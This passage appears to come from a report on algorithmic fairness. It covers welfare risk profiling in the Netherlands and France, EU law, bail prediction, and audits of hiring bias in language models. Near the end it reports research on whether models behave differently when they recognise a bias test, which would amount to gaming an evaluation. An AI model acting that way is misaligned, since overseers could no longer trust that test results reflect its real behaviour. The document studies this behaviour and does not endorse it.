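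But even with equal false positive shares, innocent people in different groups can face unequal risks of being flagged. Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to 13.70% to match the Dutch one, with the base rates unchanged. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. The rates would have differed because non-Dutch applicants included fewer innocent people per 1,000, so the same number of wrong flags would have fallen on a smaller group.

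The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

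The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. Unlike the first model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports found that, overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They reweighted the training data, using the approach described earlier. Among cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse.

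Reweighting does not guarantee equal false positive shares, so the city tested the new model. The shares for Western and non-Western applicants were now almost the same, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved extra scrutiny.

Other gaps grew after reweighting, including the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which widened substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which overstates the impossibility theorems described earlier. The first model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting made that gap larger. The city did not notice because it never checked for bias based on whether applicants had children.

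Hilde Weerts, who researches algorithmic fairness, describes a general form of this problem in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. A developer can satisfy a constraint such as equal selection of men and women in countless ways, many of which do not serve the reason for wanting equality. Amsterdam's correction met its target for nationality, but the method included no protection for parents.

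Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials about a similar risk before the pilot. He argued that reweighting might help people with a migration background on average but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. The city scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

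The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. These biases were the reverse of the first model's and the same as the caseworkers'. The model also flagged more people for investigation, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the model was no more effective than the caseworkers.

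The city judged the pilot less harshly. Its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The weak comparison with caseworkers makes it hard to decide between these assessments. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

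### Why did the bias reverse?

The threshold was too low, which explains the extra flags. Suppose half the training cases warranted investigation, but only 7% of real applications do. If the scores were accurate for the training data, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. Adjusting for the lower base rate multiplies these odds by 0.07 ÷ 0.93, which gives 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of warranting investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would easily have fixed the extra flags, but it finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

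The reversal could also reflect a change in the applicants, since the pilot took place more than a year after the test period. However, a fall in the base rate alone would probably have left non-Dutch applicants worse off again, and the pilot found the opposite. Suppose reweighting gave both groups a false positive share of 14%, at base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. The false positive rates would then be about 35% and 26%. If those rates stayed the same in the pilot but only 7% of each group warranted investigation, the false positive shares would be about 32% and 25%. A change in the applicants' features could still explain the reversal, for example if more Dutch people with several earlier benefit claims applied.

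The difference between men and women may also have been partly due to chance, which fits the city's verdict that the analysis was inconclusive. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, or 10%. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrong flags. Even if the model treated men and women equally, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of men, and the rate for women was again 22% higher, that probability would fall to about 4%. The city and the journalists also compared several groups, which made it more likely that at least one gap would appear by chance.

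The label could have produced a reversal without any change in the model. For example, a model might flag 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants from groups of equal size, when 60 of each 100 warrant investigation. If staff recognise all 60 non-Dutch cases but excuse 10 of the Dutch ones as honest mistakes, they will record 40 wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants and 50 for Dutch applicants. The Dutch would then appear 25% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The same doubt applies to the bias the city found in its caseworkers, because that finding also depended on what investigators recorded. In the handbook, the city tells developers to ask whether they can trust their labels and to look for other methods if they cannot.

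The published data are not enough to determine which of these explanations is right. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals. The totals covered eight demographic groupings, three datasets and the model before and after reweighting. Totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants do not show how the model treated non-Dutch women, so they cannot be used to test de Zwart's warning. They also leave out individual features, which would show whether the applicants had changed.

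The journalists also had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign that officials had altered them, and the results largely matched internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new results for the reweighted model also differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding error, although the overall findings were the same.

### Back to the caseworkers

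In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

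The decision returned the screening to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, argues that going back to them was also a choice that carried bias. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. These arguments are strong reasons not to treat the old process as neutral, but weaker reasons to use Smart Check, because the pilot did not show that the model was fairer than the caseworkers.

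Groot Wassink discussed human bias in a 2024 draft letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. He wrote that the city could not prevent bias, because everyone is biased, but could try to limit it, for example by having a second employee check every decision. The city also planned a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affected enforcement. The random checks could also supply the missing outcomes for people nobody suspected.

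### The objection that better tuning could not answer

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It thought treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory, objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control, and considered the use of personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

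The city responded by removing age and other variables that might introduce bias, and by taking more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. These changes addressed part of the council's advice but not its objection to the scheme as a whole. At a fraud rate of 3%, about 48 of the pilot's 1,600 applications would have been fraudulent. Even with a model that had equal error rates, the city would also have scored the other 1,552 applicants.

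De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because he thought its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may explain their opposition, but it doesn't rebut their argument. The city argued more convincingly in the Algorithm Register that more accurate screening would be more proportionate, because fewer people would be investigated unnecessarily. Caseworkers already read every application, so abandoning the model would not spare anyone from scrutiny. The model was meant to find mistakes as well as fraud, so the 3% figure understates how many applications it might usefully have caught.

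The city's case for the model depended on it reducing needless investigations, and the pilot did not show that it would. De Zwart made this point when he advised the city to end the project in November 2023. He argued that the model unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. He suggested that Amsterdam could instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

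## When does risk profiling become unacceptable?

Risk profiling means scoring people on their characteristics to decide whom to check, detain or investigate. Amsterdam voluntarily gave up Smart Check after a pilot that lasted only months. In other cases courts, regulators and lawmakers had to decide whether a system could continue, and unequal error rates were rarely their only concern.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

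The Dutch tax administration's benefits office pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance and recovers any excess later. Until 2019, the office often demanded a whole year's allowance back from parents who had made small mistakes, such as failing to document part of their own contribution. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused a payment plan based on what the family could afford.

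*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a risk model that the office began using in 2013. The model learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It then scored new applications, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. The official saw no reasons for the score, so they could not tell whether an application had been selected because of nationality. Officials also used nationality in their own searches. When they suspected some Ghanaian applicants of fraud, they looked into Ghanaian applicants as a group.

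The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that these uses of nationality were unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax administration €2.75 million the following year. Its main test was whether the data was necessary. The office needed to know whether an applicant was living in the country lawfully, but it did not need nationality to estimate the risk of a mistake. On this reasoning, showing that non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes would not have been enough to justify using nationality.

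In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The risk model caused only part of this harm. The recovery rules were older than the model, and many victims came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency. Appeals seldom helped, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A model without the nationality input would have sent fewer foreign parents and more Dutch parents into the same ruinous procedure.

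### SyRI, Rotterdam and student grants

System Risk Indication, or SyRI, was a Dutch government system for finding benefit, tax and labour fraud. The law behind it let agencies combine 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing and benefits, and flag people for investigation. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state.

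In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and it had no duty to tell people that the system had processed their data.

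The court noted a risk that SyRI would draw biased connections, for example to low income or a migration background, and said it could not verify that the government had dealt with this risk. It did not find that SyRI discriminated. The state lost because it could not show that its safeguards worked, and it did not appeal.

Outsiders who get access to a model can test it for bias, as journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. The city used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* obtained the model and its training data and published their analysis in 2023. The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, number of children, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of a person's appearance. The journalists found that it discriminated by ethnicity, age,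 sex and parenthood, and that flaws in its design made it both unfair and inaccurate. Rotterdam's audit office had warned in 2021 that fluency in Dutch could act as a proxy for ethnic background, and the city stopped using the model that year.

A profile can have this effect without machine learning. The Dutch agency for student finance chose which students to check for grant fraud based on their type of education, their age and how close they lived to their parents. None of these is ethnicity, but it investigated students with a migration background far more often. The minister apologised in March 2024, and that November the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

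### The French family-benefits algorithm

France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, has used a risk score since 2010 to help select households for checks. The current dispute over the score is harder to judge than the Dutch cases because the latest version of the model is public and fairly simple, and it leaves out the most obviously objectionable inputs.

In October 2024 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. Ten more had joined them by January 2026. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the system processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores every month.

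Cnaf replaced the model in January 2026 and published the new code. The new model looks for households that are likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the fund left out nationality, sex, address, online behaviour and the results of earlier checks. It kept economic circumstances, which it considered unavoidable.

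The model is a logistic regression, in which each characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed number, the odds ratio. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), in *Mémoire en observations*, lists many of these numbers. In the part of the model that covers months with pre-filled income declarations, they include:

| Characteristic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Benefits averaging more than €1,400 a month | 2.9 |
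| In-work benefit averaging more than €250 a month | 2.6 |
| A child over 19 in the household | 2.1 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.4 |

A household with the first three characteristics has about 16 times the odds (2.9 × 2.6 × 2.1) of an otherwise identical household in the reference category for all three. If the reference household's estimated risk were 1%, the other household's would be about 14%.

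Leaving out sex and nationality did not make the scores neutral. Cnaf's statisticians compared the households in the top 5% of scores with all recipients. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh reports that they found single mothers, people on low incomes and households with a member from outside the European Union over-represented in the top group under both the old model and the new one. Cnaf disputes that the study is reliable evidence of discrimination. It acknowledges that, because of how it is built, its model tends to select low-income households more than better-off ones, though it selects households with no income less. It adds that choosing households at random or by the highest amounts would change how heavily some groups are checked.

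Over-representation alone does not show that the model makes more mistakes about these groups. Benefits that depend on income and family circumstances need recalculating whenever someone changes jobs or a child leaves school, so there are more chances for error in the claims of people who rely on them. An accurate model would flag these people more often. The plaintiffs object that the state designed the complicated rules and then uses the resulting errors as a reason to investigate the people subject to those rules.

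The two sides also disagree about what counts as discrimination. French law prohibits treating people unequally because of their family situation or economic vulnerability, as well as their sex or origin. Cnaf replies that it needs this information to calculate benefits. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh accepts that use, but argues that it is direct discrimination when the same information makes a household more likely to be checked.

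Another dispute concerns Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. Cnaf says a human inspector decides whether to open a check, and that the model accounts for less than 1% of all its checks. But most of those checks are automatic comparisons of data. The model accounts for 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks that involve requests for documents or a visit, or about 160,000 a year.

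The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The plaintiffs want the French court to apply that reasoning here. Their best evidence is a quotation from the minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, according to which inspectors check nearly every household in the top 1% of scores, or about 138,000 of Cnaf's 13.8 million households. Human judgement therefore seems to matter mostly for households with lower scores.

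The Défenseur des droits, France's public ombudsman, gave the court an opinion in October 2025 supporting the discrimination claim, according to La Quadrature du Net. The case was still undecided at the end of January 2026, when the written phase was due to close, and the plaintiffs expected a public hearing that spring. They want the French judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply in every member state.

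### The EU ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and says authorities should judge people on what they have actually done. It lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot justify suspicion on their own.

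The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided the assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For instance, if witnesses and bank records connect someone to a robbery, police may use software to help assess that evidence, but they may not use it to predict whether someone will commit a robbery based on their age, address and marital status.

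The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, explain how it interprets the main terms. Because of the word "solely", the ban does not cover a system that also uses relevant objective facts. The Commission says these facts must make a real difference, so that developers cannot avoid the ban by adding a token one. The ban also generally does not cover forecasts about places, so a program such as PredPol could remain lawful if it did not profile individuals. The Act separately permits some tools for predicting reoffending, including tools that assess past criminal behaviour, and classes them as high-risk systems with extra duties.

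Welfare profiling usually escapes the ban for a different reason. The ban covers only criminal offences, and a model that looks for overpayments predicts administrative errors, which may be honest mistakes. The system's purpose therefore matters more than its inputs. Under the guidelines, for example, a tax authority may not search all returns for likely criminal tax offences using a profile built from traits such as dual nationality and number of children. An office that used similar inputs to look for mistakes would instead be subject to discrimination and data protection law, and possibly to the Act's separate ban on social scoring, which covers some unjustified uses of unrelated personal information.

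This boundary follows the state's power to punish, which is a sensible place to be strict, but it does not match where harm occurs very well, because the Dutch parents suffered mainly from debt recovery, an administrative procedure. Amnesty wants a broader rule and called for a ban on AI risk profiling in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

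### The case for profiling

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, is the best-known evidence in favour of risk scores. They used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 for whom a judge had to decide on pretrial release. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from age, current charge and criminal record, without using race.

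The model's predictions showed that judges treated many high-risk defendants as low-risk. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants ranked as riskiest, and about 56% of those released then failed to appear. In simulations, releasing defendants by the model's ranking could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. The study's term for these failures is "crime", but rearrests, including those for violent offences, could fall as well. When the simulation required equal release rates for all racial groups, failures to appear still fell by about 23%.

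These estimates depend on what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody observed. The researchers dealt with part of this selective-labels problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. That comparison is strong, but it covers only decisions at least as strict as those of the most lenient judges. For the headline figures, the researchers also had to assume that detained defendants resembled released ones with the same file. When they assumed instead that detained defendants were riskier, the gains were smaller but still substantial. The study was a simulation, so it does not show what happens when judges receive the scores and sometimes overrule them.

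The study also found that a model trained to imitate the judges made better decisions than the judges did. Judges apparently reacted to details that made their decisions less accurate, and the model averaged out that noise over many cases. This is a serious argument against assuming human judgement is the safer default.

The same argument applies to welfare, because ending a model returns decisions to people who may be biased in ways nobody has measured. For example, a witness at a hearing of the French Assemblée nationale quoted a 2012 circular in which Cnaf advised its offices to target people born outside the EU. Cnaf said it no longer applied the circular and had moved to a neutral algorithm. Banning the score would not stop French police from asking for someone's benefits to be checked without giving reasons, which they do several thousand times a year, according to La Quadrature du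 Net (2026). The group, which began a separate lawsuit over this cooperation in November, says the requests particularly affect young people from ethnic minorities and residents of poor neighbourhoods.

An accurate profile can also spare innocent people. Suppose 10% of all claims contain errors, but 40% of the claims that a model flags do. An office that checks 1,000 flagged claims finds 400 errors and bothers 600 people whose claims were correct. It would have to check 4,000 randomly selected claims to find as many errors, and 3,600 of those claims would be correct. But a model may select the same kinds of household every year, whereas random checks spread the burden across everyone. Whether the profile is better overall depends on how intrusive a check is and how evenly the 600 unnecessary checks are distributed.

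### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reject much of this reasoning in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. Developers justify such systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient. The paper examines eight real applications, including COMPAS, and sets out seven objections that undermine those claims:

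- A good prediction does not tell anyone which action would help.
- The recorded label differs from what the decision-maker cares about.
- The population changes after training.
- Some outcomes are hard to predict from any available data.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups.
- People cannot effectively contest the decision.
- People change their behaviour to suit the measure, which then becomes less informative.

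The first objection is the most important, because it would apply even to a perfectly calibrated and unbiased score. A defendant may miss a court date because they forgot it, could not get time off work or had nobody to look after their children. A risk score cannot show which of these is the cause, and detention is a drastic response to any of them. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates in New York City by 21%. The study covered people summoned for minor offences, so the result is not directly comparable with the bail simulation, but it shows that a court can sometimes reduce a risk substantially without predicting who poses it.

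The evidence that people's futures are hard to predict is also strong. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes a study in which 160 research teams used detailed data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best models were not very accurate and only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) similarly reports that age and number of previous convictions alone predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did.

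Defenders of profiling can answer that a weak prediction may still be better than a judge's, as the bail study suggests. Wang and colleagues, who do not claim that human decisions are better, argue that developers should carry the burden of proof because they are the ones asking for authority over other people's lives. This argument applies less fully to welfare checks than to bail, because an inspector can find out whether a benefit claim already contains an error, while a defendant detained because of a prediction has no chance to prove it wrong.

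### Which objections could debiasing cure?

Six objections recur in these disputes, and debiasing addresses only some of them.

| Objection | Example | What debiasing could do |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Dutch parents had to repay a full year's allowance over small mistakes | Nothing |
| Burden on innocent people | Cnaf's inspectors check households that made no error | Spread the burden more evenly |
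| Use of protected traits | Nationality raised Dutch parents' scores | Remove the trait and weaken its proxies |
| Opacity | The Dutch state kept SyRI's risk model secret | Nothing |
| Lack of appeal | Dutch courts upheld the repayments for years | Nothing |
| Weak predictive gain | Rotterdam's model was inaccurate | Help only if bad labels caused the weakness |

Protected traits are the most promising case for correction, but deleting them is not enough, as the French scores show. To reduce the effect of proxies, a developer usually needs to know each person's group and may have to treat people differently because of it. A government that makes this correction could therefore face a new legal objection.

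Spreading wrongful investigations evenly between groups does not reduce their number. If a model wrongly flags 150 people in one group and 50 in another group of the same size, equalising the numbers at 100 each still leaves 200 people needlessly investigated. The office can reduce that total by predicting better or checking fewer claims, and it can make each check less harmful. A letter asking for a missing payslip is easier to justify than an unannounced home visit, even if both result from the same score.

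Publishing a model can make it transparent, at least if it is as simple as Cnaf's, but this helps people contest it only if they know they were scored and have somewhere to complain. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025) points out that France has fairly extensive rules on automated decisions but few court challenges. An appeal can also leave the real grievance unaddressed, because a claimant can end the investigation by proving that their claim is correct without challenging why the model selected them.

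The most neglected objection to risk profiling may be that a model which improves little on what the agency would otherwise do cannot justify even modest harm. Cnaf reports that it detected more than €508.8 million in fraud in 2025, but this total covers every kind of check and does not show how much the score contributed. A welfare office could measure the score's contribution by also checking some randomly chosen claims and comparing the results with those of score-selected checks.

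Some would go further and make random selection the rule. According to the minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee (Cnaf, 2025), the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon targeting models, and the fund will find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would have required random selection unless specific facts suggested fraud, regardless of family situation, income or type of benefit. This would meet the objection to profiling while still letting inspectors act on evidence about a particular person. But it would also mean checking more people whose claims are correct. In the earlier example, finding the same 400 errors meant checking 3,000 more of them. Those extra checks would be hard to defend if each meant searching someone's home, though tolerable if each took ten minutes.

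## Do hiring systems repeat past discrimination?

A hiring model trained on an employer's records can repeat only the discrimination those records contain, and employers differ widely in how much they discriminate. Kline, Rose and Walters measured this in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) by sending 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large US companies. They sampled up to 125 jobs at each company, all in different counties, and sent four pairs of applications for most jobs. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They assigned schools, past jobs, ages and other details at random, so only the names differed systematically between the two groups.

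Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with white names within 30 days and 23% of those with Black names. Adjusting for the applicants' other characteristics gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. If each company received about the same number of applications, this implies a gap of about five points at those companies and a little over one point at the rest. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favoured men and others women.

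Two companies that trained the same software on their own hiring records could end up with very different models. A vendor that pooled records from many employers could pass on the hiring patterns of the most biased ones to the others.

The experiment covers only the first contact between applicants and very large employers. Discrimination may be worse elsewhere. Kline and colleagues cite a review of recent US experiments in which white applicants typically received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, compared with 9% more in their own experiment.

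### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known example of a hiring model that learned from a company's records, but it is poorly documented. Most public information about it comes from a Reuters report by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which relies on five anonymous sources. They said a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using résumés, mostly from men, that Amazon had received over ten years.

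By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring system did not treat men and women equally when rating candidates for technical jobs. The system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but could not rule out that they would use other proxies for gender. It had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people, almost at random.

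Dastin does not report how much lower women scored or what label the models were trained to predict. The label matters because a model trained to find what past applicants had in common would favour men simply because more men had applied. A model trained to predict whom managers hired would be less likely to favour men unless managers had hired men at a higher rate.

Accounts of how Amazon used the tool also differ. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can find proxies for sex in a résumé, but it does not show that any woman was denied a job because of them.

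### Which applicants do language models favour?

An employer can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge applicants without training it on any hiring records. The model's biases then come from its original training text and its developer's later training. Researchers audit these models much as they audit employers, by changing the name on an otherwise identical résumé.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which represent a document as a list of numbers. The study used them to compare 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each description. Résumés with white names were favored in 85.1% of tests and those with Black names in 8.6%. Men's names were favored in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names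 were favored over Black men's in every test. These percentages count statistically significant differences and don't measure how large the differences were.

The result for race depended on how common the names were. The main test used white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have penalised rare names rather than Black ones. This would still disadvantage many Black applicants, because distinctively Black names are rarer.

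Most newer models show the opposite bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted Kline and colleagues' experiment for 14 language models. They used about 6,000 real job postings and 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, and asked each model whether a candidate should get a phone interview, yes or no.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model that favoured men. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

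These averages understate how often a name changed the decision. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, at 3.0 points, but its decisions for the two candidates differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The decision favored the Black name in about 60% of those pairs and the white name in about 40%, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average. Some of the differences may have been random variation, since a model can give different answers to the same request even at settings meant to prevent this.

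Tests on more recent models found almost no gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted candidates with Black and white names at rates that differed by 0.2 percentage points, within the range of chance. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any demographic difference in the rankings.

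This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers used only 12 basic profiles in each field and signalled race and gender only through names. A real résumé may also reveal them through clubs, colleges or writing style.

### Equal shortlists and unequal pay

The direction of a model's gender bias can depend on the decision it is making. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women than men and rated women as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them.

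Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) examined pay in more detail in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, with identical education, skills and work history. Five mostly older models then estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. All five gave the male versions higher estimates in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. Differences by race were less consistent.

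Part of this gap came from the wording. The researchers had described men in stereotypically male terms, such as "technical lead", and women in stereotypically female ones, such as "people manager". In a smaller test of 300 résumés, they gave both versions the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four in the senior role.

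Wording matters in practice because applicants choose how to describe themselves. A model that links typically male language to a higher salary could disadvantage women even if an employer removed every name. Amazon's tool disadvantaged women in a similar way when it favoured "executed" and "captured". An employer that checked only its shortlist would miss a disadvantage in pay.

### Why do the audits disagree?

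Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction of the bias changed because developers changed the training that follows the initial stage of predicting text. On this account, early models reproduced the preference for white names in their training text, later methods overcorrected it, and the newest methods have brought some models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap.

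The explanation is plausible but unproven. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare the same model before and after the later training. Wilson and Caliskan's results offer some support, because the embedding models they tested were built on a model trained only to predict text. But name frequency could also explain their main finding.

Differences between models do not explain all of the disagreement, because the details of the task also matter. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that the direction of race and gender effects varied with the résumé as well as the model. For example, one DeepSeek model rated a human resources résumé higher with a woman's name than with no name, but a man's name had no such effect. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that how the task is framed and gendered language in job descriptions may also affect which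 sex a model favours.

Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave their models four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. When later asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the equal rankings do not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference.

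The researchers then disguised the test by using candidates of varying quality. The models described it as a fairness test in only 2% of cases, and there was still no detectable racial gap. Recognizing the test therefore probably isn't the only reason for the good results.

### Can an employer instruct a model to be fair?

An employer cannot retrain a commercial model, but it can tell the model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With simple prompts, the instructions worked well, and interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in the four open models in the study.

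The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details added, racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the instructions were the same. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

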